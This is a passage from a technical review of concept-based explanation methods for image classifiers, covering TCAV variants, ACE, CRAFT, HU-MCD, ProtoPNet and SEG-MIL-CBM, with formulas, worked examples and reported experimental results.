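*Visual-TCAV* keeps a single direction but also uses it to locate the concept in the image. It takes the mean activations of the concept images, subtracts those of the random images, and averages the result over all positions. This gives one weight $p_k$ per channel, as in Net2Vec but without masks. The concept map $M$ is the weighted sum of an image's activation maps, with negative values set to zero, as in CE-FAM.

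If the weights for "striped" partly describe grass, the map may highlight the grass, which gives the user a chance to notice. But the method fails on the square of animals because the striped and plain pairs have the same mean, so subtracting one mean from the other leaves no direction.

To measure how much a concept contributes to a class score, the method uses integrated gradients. This technique adds up an activation's effect as all activations grow from zero to their actual values:

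$$\mathrm{IG}_i=a_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial h}{\partial a_i}(\alpha a)\,d\alpha$$

For the zebra score $\min(s,1)$ with $s=2$, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The result is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full zebra score, where TCAV found no sensitivity. The concept's attribution is a sum over channels and positions, with rescaled versions of $p_k$ and $M$ as weights:

$$\mathrm{Attr}=\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}\sum_k p_k\,\mathrm{IG}_{k,ij}$$

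The method's main test resembles the caption experiment. The researchers trained five networks on images of cucumbers, taxis and zebras. Each network had a coloured letter tag on a different share of its training images: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They then gave the test images the wrong tags. Lower accuracy on these images meant that a network relied more on the tag and less on the object.

The attributions largely tracked these changes. TCAV gave the objects very similar scores in the first four networks, although the objects' importance varied a lot. The scores did reflect real sensitivity to the objects, since all four networks classified more than 95% of untagged images correctly, but TCAV doesn't measure how much a network relies on the objects.

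The fifth network had learned to classify any image without a "C" or "T" tag as a zebra. *Visual-TCAV* correctly gave the "Z" tag almost no attribution. But in networks with more than two classes, it counts only positive contributions, so it can't show that the "C" and "T" tags counted against "zebra". The researchers had to test the network on different tags to find the rule.

### Removing sets of concepts

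More recent work removes concepts from the activations and checks whether the prediction changes. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) argues that sensitivity scores can't show whether a concept is necessary or sufficient for a prediction. It defines an abductive explanation as a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction whichever other concepts are removed. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose removal changes the prediction.

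Let $z$ be the activations just before the classifier head $g$, let $k$ be the prediction, and let $\mathrm{erase}(z,T)$ remove the set of concepts $T$. For a vocabulary $V$, an abductive explanation $A$ and a contrastive explanation $B$ satisfy

$$g(\mathrm{erase}(z,T))=k\ \text{ for every } T\subseteq V\setminus A,\qquad g(\mathrm{erase}(z,B))\neq k$$

and no smaller set contained in *A* or *B* meets the same condition.

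Suppose a network predicts "ship" if it detects a harbour, or if it detects both a boat and the sea. In an image with all three, the abductive explanations are {harbour} and {boat, sea}. The contrastive ones are {harbour, boat} and {harbour, sea}. Removing any single concept leaves the prediction unchanged, so testing the concepts one at a time would suggest that none of them matters.

Canizales and colleagues obtain concept vectors from CLIP by averaging its vectors for captions such as "a photo of a harbour". A linear map converts the classifier's activations into CLIP's space, where the method removes the concepts, and a second map converts the result back for the classifier head. For a single concept with vector $c$ of length 1, the simplest removal subtracts the part of $z$ that points along $c$:

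$$z'=z-(c\cdot z)\,c$$

When concept vectors overlap, removing one concept would also change the strength of others, so the team's version makes the smallest change that keeps those other strengths fixed. The team compared it with two existing removal methods.

With 150 to 300 concepts, there are too many sets to test them all. The team therefore assumes that putting a removed concept back never changes a prediction away from the original class, so one run of the classifier head is enough to check a set. In tests that started from abductive explanations and put random concepts back, the prediction stayed the same between 53% and 99% of the time, depending on the network and class. At the low end, calling the explanation "sufficient" is too strong. The definition of a contrastive explanation does not depend on this assumption, but two of the three search methods shrink sets by dropping one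 concept at a time, and they may miss a smaller set when the assumption fails.

The experiments covered five classifiers and used photographs of animals and vehicles (RIVAL10) and satellite images (EuroSAT). For each classifier, the team studied one group of correct predictions and one group of errors. The most frequent explanations were mostly the same in two random halves of a group, and ten or fewer explanations were usually enough to cover every image in the group. Explanations with one or two concepts applied to more images than longer ones did. The groups included only images for which removing the whole vocabulary changed the prediction, so the coverage figures leave out predictions that depend on something the vocabulary can't express.

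A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged which concepts were relevant to each class. Plausible explanations were more common than implausible ones, but many explanations mixed relevant and irrelevant concepts. One frequent explanation for "ship" combined boat, wreck and sea with sausage. The classifier might rely on some feature that ships share with sausages, or the CLIP vector for "sausage" might capture something besides sausages.

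Canizales and colleagues' own checks show that removal is incomplete. They trained separate detectors on the classifiers' activations to score each concept from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). On a set of test images, the "horns" detector gave 0.65 for a ResNet18 after the activations passed through CLIP's space and back with nothing removed, and 0.42 when the method removed "horns" along the way. For VGG19, the round trip alone reduced the score from 0.99 to 0.44, and removing "horns" lowered it only to 0.28. The team counts any decrease as a success, but a prediction that stays the same after such a removal may still depend on what remains of the concept. A changed prediction is stronger evidence that the classifier uses the concept, provided that the round trip alone doesn't change the prediction and that the removed direction really represents horns.

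## ACE, CRAFT and HU-MCD: regions found without labels

A network may rely on something that nobody has thought to name. In *CRAFT* (2023), Fel, Picard and colleagues describe a ResNet-50 that classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. Their method traced the mistake to two groups of image regions, which they interpreted as "dirt" and "ski pants". People often wear ski pants to shovel snow, and the network apparently mistook the astronaut's trousers for them. Few researchers would have thought to collect pictures of ski pants to test this classifier.

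ACE, CRAFT and HU-MCD work without concept labels. Each method cuts images of one class into regions and groups the regions that the network represents similarly. People then try to name the groups. The methods differ mainly in how they present a region to the network and how they define similarity.

| | ACE | CRAFT | HU-MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | segment of similar colour | rectangular crop | outline from a segmentation model |
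| Input to the network | enlarged segment on grey | enlarged crop | segment in its original position, everything else masked |
| Two regions share a concept if | their activations are nearest to the same cluster centre | both contain a large amount of the same component | their activations fit the same subspace best |
| Importance | TCAV score | Sobol index | contribution to the class score |

### ACE: clusters of enlarged segments

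Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) introduced ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation) in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. They took 50 training images from each of 100 ImageNet classes and divided every image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, giving about 7,250 segments per class. The coarse segments can capture whole objects, while the fine ones capture parts and textures.

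ACE enlarges each segment to the network's input size, fills the space around it with grey and records the activations in a late layer. K-means clustering then divides the segments into 25 groups by repeatedly assigning each segment to the nearest group centre and moving each centre to the mean of its segments. Finally, ACE uses the TCAV score to measure each group's importance.

Before scoring, ACE discards outliers. It keeps only the 40 segments closest to each centre, so at most 1,000 of the 7,250 remain. It also drops groups that come from too few images. This filtering removes an irrelevant patch of grass in a single photograph of a police van, but it could also remove a rare feature that causes a few of the network's errors.

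Enlarging the segments discards their original size. One group contained a car window twice as large as another. Near and distant cars, which had separate clusters of LoCEs, could therefore end up together in ACE. However, ACE found separate groups for wavy, calm and shiny sea, all with similarly high TCAV scores. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network represents the three surfaces differently.

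Thirty people picked the odd one out of six images, which tested whether the groups looked coherent. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's groups and 97% of the time for labelled concepts from Broden. They agreed less on what the groups showed, and on average 56% gave the most common word or a synonym when asked for a one-word description.

To test importance, the team added or removed groups in 1,000 new images. The five highest-scoring groups alone restored about 80% of the original accuracy, and removing them caused errors on more than 80% of the images the network had classified correctly. A method could do well on this test just by finding large regions, so in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023) plot accuracy against the share of pixels removed. They also point out that a single "concept" covering the whole object would give the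 steepest fall in accuracy but explain very little.

In ACE's results, the most important group for "basketball" showed players' jerseys, not the ball. The researchers checked 50 training images and found a jersey in 48 of them. They also pasted pieces from a class's four most important groups at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, including zebras, the network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly, even though the pieces were not in their normal arrangement.

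### CRAFT: activations as sums of components

K-means assigns each segment to exactly one group, which is a poor fit for a region that shows both fur and grass. CRAFT allows a region to contain several concepts in different amounts. It collects the images that the network assigns to a class, correctly or not, and cuts them into rectangular crops. It enlarges each crop, runs it through the network and averages each activation map to one number. For *n* crops and *p* channels, this gives a table *A* with *n* rows and *p* columns.

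Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates this table as the product of two smaller ones:

$$\min_{U\ge 0,\;W\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\,\|A-UW^{T}\|_F^2$$

The expression being minimized is half the sum of the squared errors over all entries. Each column of *W* is a concept vector with one weight per channel, and each row of *U* gives the amount of each concept in one crop. Fel and colleagues used 25 concepts. The program alternates between improving *U* with *W* fixed and improving *W* with *U* fixed.

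Suppose a layer has channels for "fluffy", "brown" and "green". One crop shows only fur, another only dry grass, and a third shows half of each:

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}4&2&0\\0&2&4\\2&2&2\end{pmatrix}}_{A}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}}_{U}\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}4&2&0\\0&2&4\end{pmatrix}}_{W^{T}}$$

The factorisation represents the third crop as half fur and half grass. K-means would have to assign the crop to one of the two, even though it is equally far from both. The factorisation also allows a channel to contribute to several concepts, as the "brown" channel does here.

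Since CRAFT allows no negative numbers, concepts can only add to the activations, not cancel each other. A CRAFT vector therefore describes what a region contains, whereas a LoCE, which can have negative weights, describes how the region differs from its surroundings. For the same reason, CRAFT needs a layer without negative activations, such as one that follows a ReLU.

The solution may not be unique, as Fel and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose every crop of fur also shows some grass, and the activations are (3, 2, 1), (1, 2, 3) and (2, 2, 2). The concepts (4, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 4) reproduce these activations exactly, with amounts of 0.75 and 0.25 for the first crop. The concepts (3, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 3) do too. The activations alone therefore don't determine whether the concept is "fur" or "fur with some grass". Fel and colleagues found little variation in their fidelity scores between runs,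 but runs with similar scores could still have found different concepts.

### Subconcepts, importance and maps

Late layers tend to merge different images of a class, so a CRAFT concept can be a confusing mixture. When a user can't interpret one, CRAFT selects the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and factorises their activations in an earlier layer. This splits the concept into subconcepts, and the user can repeat the process.

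To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network. It repeats this many times and calculates the total Sobol index of each concept *i*:

$$S_i^{T}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

*Y* is the class score, and $M_{\sim i}$ is the random numbers for every concept except *i*. The numerator is the average variance that remains in *Y* when only concept *i* can change.

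Unlike the TCAV score, the Sobol index reflects the size of an effect. For the zebra score 10*m* + 0.01*s*, TCAV gave the mane *m* and the stripes *s* the same score of 1. If both are present at strength 1, their Sobol indices are about 0.999999 and 0.000001. But the index has no sign, so a concept that lowers the class score can rank as high as one that raises it.

CRAFT can also show where a concept lies in an image. Making a heatmap requires calculating how the amount of the concept changes with the pixels, but this amount is the result of an optimisation. Fel and colleagues calculate the change by implicit differentiation, which uses the fact that the amounts must still be optimal after a small change in the activations. With a single concept vector *w*, the best amount for activations *a* is $a\cdot w/\|w\|^2$, so its gradient is $w/\|w\|^2$. For the fur vector (4, 2, 0) this is (0.2,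 0.1, 0). Continuing the calculation back to the pixels gives a heatmap for "fur" rather than for the class.

### Can people predict the network?

Fel and colleagues tested whether CRAFT helps people predict a network's decisions. Participants studied five images with the network's predictions and an explanation, then predicted its decisions on seven new images without explanations. They did this three times. The scores below are their average accuracy divided by that of people who saw no explanations. Each CRAFT and ACE group had 22 to 32 people.

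| Task | Best heatmap | ACE | CRAFT, concepts only | CRAFT with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| husky or wolf, biased network | 1.34 | 1.15 | 1.38 | 1.53 |
| types of leaves | 1.13 | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.15 |
| kit fox or red fox | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

In the husky task, people given CRAFT's explanations were right 94% of the time, compared with 62% without explanations. CRAFT's lead over the best heatmap in the leaf task is too small to mean much with groups of this size. In the fox task, which used difficult failure cases, people did worse with concept explanations than with none.

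A separate study with 73 people tested the subconcepts. Participants had to find the one crop out of five that came from a different concept of the same class. Machine-learning experts found it 70% of the time for concepts and 75% for subconcepts, a difference that was not statistically significant. Other participants found it 61% of the time for concepts and 67% for subconcepts. When asked whether a crop fitted better with a concept or its subconcept, both groups chose the subconcept about three quarters of the time.

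### What the factorisation leaves out

To test faithfulness, Fel and colleagues removed concepts from the rebuilt activations of 100,000 images. The class score fell faster when they removed concepts in order of Sobol index than in order of TCAV score. This supports the Sobol ranking, but the test can't detect anything the factorisation missed.

Even a small error in CRAFT's approximation of the activations can matter. If the classifier head has a weight of 100 for some channel, an error of 0.1 in that channel changes the class score by 10. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) took images that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly and replaced their activations with CRAFT's approximation. For the class "train", only 40% of the predictions were still correct.

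That class was unusually bad. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, found that CRAFT's approximation preserved 97.6% of predictions over 500 ImageNet classes. Still, the average is little comfort to someone who wants to explain the network's trains. FACE reduces the problem by adding a penalty for changed predictions:

$$\tfrac12\|A-UW^{T}\|_F^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(h(A)\,\|\,h(UW^{T})\big)$$

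KL divergence measures how much the approximation changes the class probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In Akash and colleagues' comparison, FACE preserved 99.8% of predictions. The penalty can also change the explanation. For rabbits, the most important concept was the head in CRAFT and the fur on the body in FACE.

### The problem of isolated segments

ACE assumes that a wheel on a grey background produces roughly the same activations as the wheel in its photograph, but the network was probably never trained on images of wheels on grey backgrounds. ACE also enlarges the wheel, so filters that respond to small wheels may no longer respond to it.

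Grey and black backgrounds can also mislead a network. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, recall that ResNets tend to predict "maze" or "crossword" when random squares of an image are covered. In their own tests, a ResNet-50 often mistook prairie grouse for black grouse when the bird was blacked out. The network can also use the outline of the covered area, so a hole in the shape of sunglasses can lead it to predict sunglasses.

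CRAFT's rectangular crops need no padding, and many networks are trained on crops, so these inputs are closer to their training data. But CRAFT still enlarges the crops, and a rectangle usually includes some background. *Cluster Paths* (2025) reports that CRAFT's top concepts for blond and brown hair reflected yellow walls and dark backgrounds. This may correctly describe the network, which sometimes mistook brown hair for blond in images with warm colours, but it could also partly reflect what the crops happened to contain.

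When a region is left in its photograph, its activations also reflect the real surroundings. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) isolates its segments for this reason, but the artificial background then influences their activations instead.

### HU-MCD: masking inside the network

Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) try to remove both influences in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (HU-MCD). They get regions from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines objects and parts without needing their names. For each of 400 images per class, they keep the finest division into segments that cover at least 1% of the image.

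The segments stay at their original size and position. HU-MCD adapts Balasubramanian and Feizi's layer masking, which passes a mask through the CNN together with the image:

1. Before each convolution, set the hidden positions to zero.
2. Fill a narrow band around the visible region with averages of neighbouring values, so that there is no artificial edge.
3. After the convolution, treat a position as visible if its filter touched at least one visible position.
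4. At the end, average the activations over the visible positions only.

Balasubramanian and Feizi measured a ResNet-50's accuracy while hiding more and more of each image in random order. The table gives the average accuracy over the whole process.

| Hidden pieces | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 squares | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| irregular segments | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

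Layer masking clearly helps, though less with irregular segments, which are closer to the regions in ACE and HU-MCD. These results are averaged over levels of masking that range from a nearly complete image to a nearly empty one. HU-MCD works at the nearly empty end, which is more difficult, because it may hide up to 99% of an image to isolate one segment.

Grobrügge and colleagues also changed the masking procedure. Filling the band around a small segment such as a tyre would blur its outline, so they start masking only after the first convolution. This deliberately leaves the isolation incomplete, because the 7 × 7 filters in that convolution still take in a thin strip of the real surroundings. If a segment covers more than a quarter of the image, they shrink it first, so that a background segment does not reveal the shape of the object in front.

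### Subspaces and completeness

HU-MCD takes its definition of a concept from MCD, a method by Vielhaben and colleagues. A concept is a subspace of activation space, such as a plane, rather than a single direction. Two regions can share a concept even if their activation vectors are at right angles, as long as both vectors lie in the same plane. To find these subspaces, HU-MCD approximates each region's vector as a combination of a few others and groups regions whose vectors can represent each other. It then keeps the main directions of each group.

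Any activation vector φ can then be split into one component $\phi^l$ per concept and a remainder. If *w* contains the classifier head's weights for a class, each component contributes $r^l=\phi^l\cdot w$ to the class score. Suppose one concept covers the direction (1, 0, 0), another covers (1, 1, 0), and the remainder covers (0, 0, 1). With φ = (3, 2, 1) and *w* = (2, 1, 1), the contributions are as follows.

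| | Component of φ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| first concept | (1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| second concept | (2, 2, 0) | 6 |
| remainder | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |

They add up to 9, the full class score apart from a constant. This only works in a layer with nothing but linear steps after it. The completeness score measures how much of the weight vector the concepts cover:

$$\eta=1-\frac{\|w^{\perp}\|^2}{\|w\|^2}$$

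Here $w^{\perp}$ is the part of *w* outside all the concepts. In the example it is (0, 0, 1), so η = 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83.

This helps show how much an explanation leaves out, which ACE doesn't measure. But it doesn't show whether the concepts are meaningful, because the contributions add up for any choice of subspaces once the remainder is included. A random subspace with half of the layer's dimensions would have a completeness of about 0.5, so a score needs to be compared with that of random subspaces of the same size. HU-MCD also splits the activations of isolated segments, so the contributions add up to the score of each segment on its own. That score may differ from what the segment adds to the score of the whole photograph.

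### Does HU-MCD solve the problem?

Grobrügge and colleagues compared HU-MCD with ACE and MCD in a study of 41 people. Each question showed a test image with one region highlighted and five groups of example regions from the same class. Participants chose the group they thought the region belonged to. They also marked which groups they could recognise and described each of those in one or two words.

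| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct group | 70% | 43% | 31% |
| recognisable groups | 67% | 46% | 50% |
| recognisable groups with a distinct description | 61% | 38% | 38% |

HU-MCD's groups were much easier to understand. ACE scored 43% on this task and 99% on the earlier one, which was to find an odd one out. That is easier than distinguishing five groups from the same class, especially if some are near-duplicates like the three kinds of sea.

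To test faithfulness, the team removed or added concepts in order of importance in 500 images from ten ImageNet classes. Removing concepts reduced accuracy faster with HU-MCD than with the other methods. When the team added concepts to a fully masked image, HU-MCD did as well as MCD or better, while ACE was close to chance. ACE was at a disadvantage because it used one ranking per class, whereas the other methods ranked concepts separately for each image.

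HU-MCD differs from ACE in its segments, masking, clustering and importance scores, and any of these could explain the improvement, so these results don't show that the masking works. SAM learned from masks that people had checked or drawn, so its clean outlines would probably make the groups easier to recognise even on a grey background. Running HU-MCD with grey padding and everything else unchanged would isolate the effect of masking. A more direct test would compare a segment's activations when it is shown alone with those at the same positions in the full photograph, then repeat the comparison with the surroundings replaced.

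### Discovered groups and named concepts

Some discoveries would be hard to anticipate, such as the human hands that HU-MCD found in photographs of tailed frogs. But participants could not recognise a third of HU-MCD's groups. Even a group that looks coherent may not reflect anything the network has learned. When Fel and colleagues ran CRAFT on a network with random weights, it still produced concepts, mostly based on colour.

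Human choices also affect which concepts are discovered. Researchers decide how to divide the images and how many groups to look for, and SAM tends to produce regions that people regard as objects or parts. None of the three methods would easily find a feature that has no region of its own, such as the distance between two eyes.

Akash and colleagues combine concept discovery with naming because, they argue, the same unnamed component may highlight the body of a guitar in one image and the fretboard in another. Their method, LAD, uses a language model to propose 25 phrases for each class, such as "pointy ears" for cats, and CLIP to estimate where each phrase applies. It keeps the resulting maps fixed as the table *U* and learns only the concept vectors *W* that best reproduce the classifier's activations.

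On the 500 ImageNet classes, LAD scored higher than FACE in the concept-addition test (0.973 against 0.952) and lower in the removal test (0.902 against 0.939). Using named concepts therefore sacrificed little faithfulness on these tests, but it again limits explanations to a fixed vocabulary. If "ski pants" is not among the 25 phrases for "shovel", LAD must represent that feature with the named concepts that fit best, and their labels will be misleading.

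Discovered groups are therefore most useful as hypotheses. After ACE links basketball to jerseys, a researcher can collect photographs of jerseys without a ball and of basketball games without jerseys. The researcher can then use the network's predictions on these photographs to see whether it relies on the jerseys, without cutting them out of any image.

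## ProtoPNet and SEG-MIL-CBM: classifiers built on image regions

ACE, CRAFT and HU-MCD explain a classifier that is already trained, so they need a further step to find out whether its predictions use the regions they find. The alternative is to design a classifier that computes its class scores from regions, so that each region's contribution is part of the calculation and doesn't have to be estimated afterwards. However, a user still has to know whether a region's score comes from that region, and whether the score reflects what the label or example image suggests.

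### ProtoPNet: comparison with stored patches

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the prototypical part network (ProtoPNet), which classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. A CNN first turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of activation pixels. The network then compares each activation pixel with a set of stored vectors called prototypes, ten for each of 200 species. The similarity between image *x* and prototype $p_j$ depends only on the closest activation pixel *z*:

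$$s_j(x)=\max_{z}\ \log\frac{\|z-p_j\|^2+1}{\|z-p_j\|^2+\epsilon}$$

The small constant ε keeps the result finite when the distance is zero. The score of class *k* is a weighted sum of the similarities, $\sum_j w_{kj}s_j(x)$.

Suppose there are two species with two prototypes each, and the photograph has only three positions. With ε = 0.0001, the similarities are as follows.

| Prototype | Squared distance to head | to wing | to sky | Similarity |
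|---|---|---|---|---|
| woodpecker head | 0.01 | 2 | 4 | 4.6 |
| woodpecker wing | 2 | 0.04 | 4 | 3.3 |
| jay head | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 1.1 |
| jay wing | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.7 |

If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other, the woodpecker scores 7.9 and the jay 1.8. The explanation shows these same numbers next to the matching patches. For a real photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, Chen and colleagues report a similarity of 6.499 between the bird's head and a stored head, and 4.392 between its wing and a stored wing.

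Training has three stages and needs only the species labels:

1. Train the CNN and the prototypes together. Besides classification errors, the loss penalises images that have no activation pixel close to a prototype of their own species, and activation pixels that are close to prototypes of other species.
2. Replace each prototype with the nearest activation pixel from a training photograph of the same species.
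3. Keep everything else fixed and adjust the class weights, pushing those between a species and other species' prototypes towards zero.

The second stage moves the prototypes so that the network can show a real patch for each one, but this could also change predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays correct if the prototypes move only a little and the top two class scores are far enough apart. For *m* prototypes per class, the required gap is $2m\log((1+\delta)(2-\delta))$, where δ is between 0 and 1 and limits how far the prototypes may move. The product inside the logarithm is always greater than 2, so with ten prototypes per class the gap must be at least about 13.9, which means the theorem covers only confident predictions.

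On photographs cropped to the bird, ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points below to 2.9 points above that of the same CNN without prototypes. With ResNet-34, for example, ProtoPNet's accuracy was 79.2%, compared with 82.3% for the CNN alone. Adding the class scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8% but tripled the number of prototypes behind each prediction.

### Similar activations, different appearances

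*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such models, attributes ProtoPNet's reputation for interpretability to its simple final layer, its exclusive reliance on prototypes and the meaningfulness of those prototypes. The design guarantees the first two, but whether a match between two activation pixels means anything to a person has to be tested.

*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) argues that the explanations work only if the network scores patches as similar exactly when people see them as similar. The paper tests whether each kind of similarity implies the other.

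The first experiment changed pixel values to make a prototype match a different part of the bird. The changes were at most 8 on a scale of 255, too small for a person to notice. In one photograph, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head before the change but matched the stomach even more strongly afterward, and the network still named the right species.

To measure how often this works, they took 200 correctly classified photographs and tried to move each of the five best-matching prototypes to an arbitrary place. At least one attempt succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 and 93.0% with a ResNet-34.

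Noise designed to mislead a network is a severe test, and it also reduced these networks' classification accuracy to zero when Hoffmann and colleagues designed it to change the predictions. Their second experiment is closer to ordinary use. They applied strong JPEG compression to all the images of 100 randomly chosen species and left the images of the other 100 unchanged. Such a difference might arise by accident if a dataset combines photographs from different sources. The networks learned to use the compression as evidence of the species.

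| CNN | Accuracy with the same compression as in training | Accuracy without compression |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

Half of the species had identical photographs in both tests, so the whole drop in accuracy comes from the other half. For the ResNet-18, accuracy on those species must have fallen by about 70 points. Similarities to the prototypes also dropped sharply when the compression was absent, although the birds looked almost the same. A user who saw a matching head next to a stored head would naturally assume that its shape or colour explained the match, and the explanation would not reveal the role of compression. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) had already proposed adding a separate explanation to each prototype, since a picture of a patch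 doesn't show which property matters.

The remedies helped but did not solve the problem. Training on deliberately disturbed images reduced the success rate of the first attack from 99.5% to 34.0% for the ResNet-18, but its accuracy on normal photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3%. Compressing random training images of all species made the similarities less erratic and kept accuracy on uncompressed photographs within two points of that of the standard networks. But this works only for a disturbance that someone has thought of. Hoffmann and colleagues worry most about medical images, in which a user may be unable to recognise an implausible match.

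### Which pixels produce the match

To show where a prototype matches, ProtoPNet enlarges the 7 × 7 map of similarities and draws a box around the highest 5% of values. The box marks the position of the best match, but the CNN's receptive fields are large, so the similarity at the head could depend partly on the tail.

*Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) proposes changing the image outside the box and checking whether the similarity changes. To reduce such changes, it also proposes passing each training image through the network twice, once in full and once with everything outside the matching region masked, and training the network to give similar results. This encourages prototypes to depend on local evidence but does not guarantee it.

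The box can also make a network seem to rely on the background more than it does. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) examined ProtoTree, a related classifier that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. In the enlarged maps, 35.4% of its prototypes and 51.9% of the matching patches in test images appeared to show background instead of the bird. With PRP, a method that traces a similarity back through the network to individual pixels, only 0.5% did.

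*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) builds the restriction into a vision transformer, where self-attention would otherwise mix information between patches. It computes the features of each part only from the patches assigned to that part. Part *k* then contributes the following amount to the score of class *c*:

$$z_c^{(k)}=s\,w_k\big(\cos(\bar f_k,P_{ck})-1\big)$$

Here $\bar f_k$ describes the part in the image, $P_{ck}$ is the prototype of that part for the class, $w_k$ is the part's share of the object's area, and *s* is a learned scale. Similar terms compare pairs of parts, and the class score is exactly the sum of all these terms. With a positive scale, a perfect match contributes zero and every mismatch lowers the score. For example, if *s* is 20, a wing that covers 30% of a bird and has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the prototype lowers the class score by 0.6 points. The terms depend partly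 on what lies outside the part, because the area share $w_k$ depends on the outline of the whole object.

A prototype restricted to a region can still represent more than one concept. In PIP-Net, a later network in which each channel serves as a prototype, users see the ten patches that activate a channel most. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) shows that some channels have patches with no clear concept in common, and introduces a method for splitting these channels into separate concepts. Channels with several meanings were also a problem in Network Dissection, but PIP-Net's channels were designed to be the explanation.

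A few strong matches may not account for a ProtoPNet prediction, because the model has 2,000 prototypes for birds and a user sees only a handful. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) extends abductive explanations, which identify sufficient evidence for a prediction, to prototype networks with different similarity measures.

### SEG-MIL-CBM: a class score from segments

Unlike ProtoPNet's prototypes, the concepts in a concept bottleneck model have names, but the model usually gives each concept one score for the whole image, so it doesn't show where the evidence is. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) uses prototypes to tie each named concept to a region, but in one configuration for birds, the mean IoU with labelled regions was only 0.28. SEG-MIL-CBM (Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues, *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, 2025) starts from outlined segments instead.

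SEG-MIL-CBM uses three existing models to prepare each image. CLIP selects from a long list the 32 or 64 concepts that best fit the image, a detector called Grounding DINO draws boxes where it finds them, and SAM turns the boxes into outlined segments. The method discards segments that cover more than half of the image and merges those that overlap heavily. It keeps 5 or 15 segments, depending on the dataset.

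The classifier processes each segment separately, with the rest of the image masked. An encoder turns segment *i* into a vector $h_i$, and a linear layer turns this vector into a list of concept scores $z_i$. Training encourages the concept scores to resemble CLIP's scores for the same segment. A small network uses $h_i$ to calculate an attention weight $\alpha_{i,y}$ for each class *y*, and the weights for a class add up to 1 over all segments. The class score is

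$$\ell_y=\sum_i \alpha_{i,y}\,(w_y\cdot z_i+b_y)$$

where $w_y$ contains the concept weights for the class and $b_y$ is a constant. Some versions also adjust for the size of the segment.

Suppose an image has two segments, and the class "waterbird" has weights of 1 for "webbed feet" and 0.5 for "water", with no constant term.

| Segment | "Webbed feet" | "Water" | Segment score | Attention | Contribution |
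|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 2 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| lake | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The class score of 2.1 can also be divided by concept, with 1.6 from "webbed feet" and 0.5 from "water". Eisenberg and colleagues show these contributions as the explanation and leave out the constant because it contains no evidence from the image.

The division is exact, but it explains only the last step. The encoder is an ordinary deep network, and the sum doesn't show how it computed a score of 2 for "webbed feet". The score might reflect the colour of the feathers or the outline of the mask. Masking ensures that the rest of the photograph can't affect a segment's concept scores, which ProtoPNet does not guarantee. But like ACE's isolated segments, the masked inputs don't look like normal photographs.

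A segment's contribution also differs from the effect of removing it. The lake contributed +0.3 to the class score, but removing it would raise the score by 0.15, to 2.25, because the bird's attention weight would rise to 1.

### Accuracy and shortcuts

With a vision transformer as its encoder, SEG-MIL-CBM reached 78.5% accuracy on ImageNet and 77.4% on 200 bird species. A linear classifier on CLIP's features, which used no concepts, reached 80.2% and 81.0%.

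Eisenberg and colleagues hoped that separate segments would help the classifier ignore misleading backgrounds. They tested this on the Waterbirds dataset, in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the classifier does worst.

| Classifier | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 97.3% | 60.0% |
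| GroupDRO | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| DFR | 94.2% | 92.9% |
| SALF-CBM | 78.9% | 65.1% |
| SEG-MIL-CBM | 85.7% | 72.0% |

Eisenberg and colleagues had to reimplement SALF-CBM, another bottleneck model with concept maps. SEG-MIL-CBM had the best worst-group accuracy of the concept-based models, but it was 14 to 21 points behind GroupDRO and DFR, which are training methods that target weak groups but offer no explanations.

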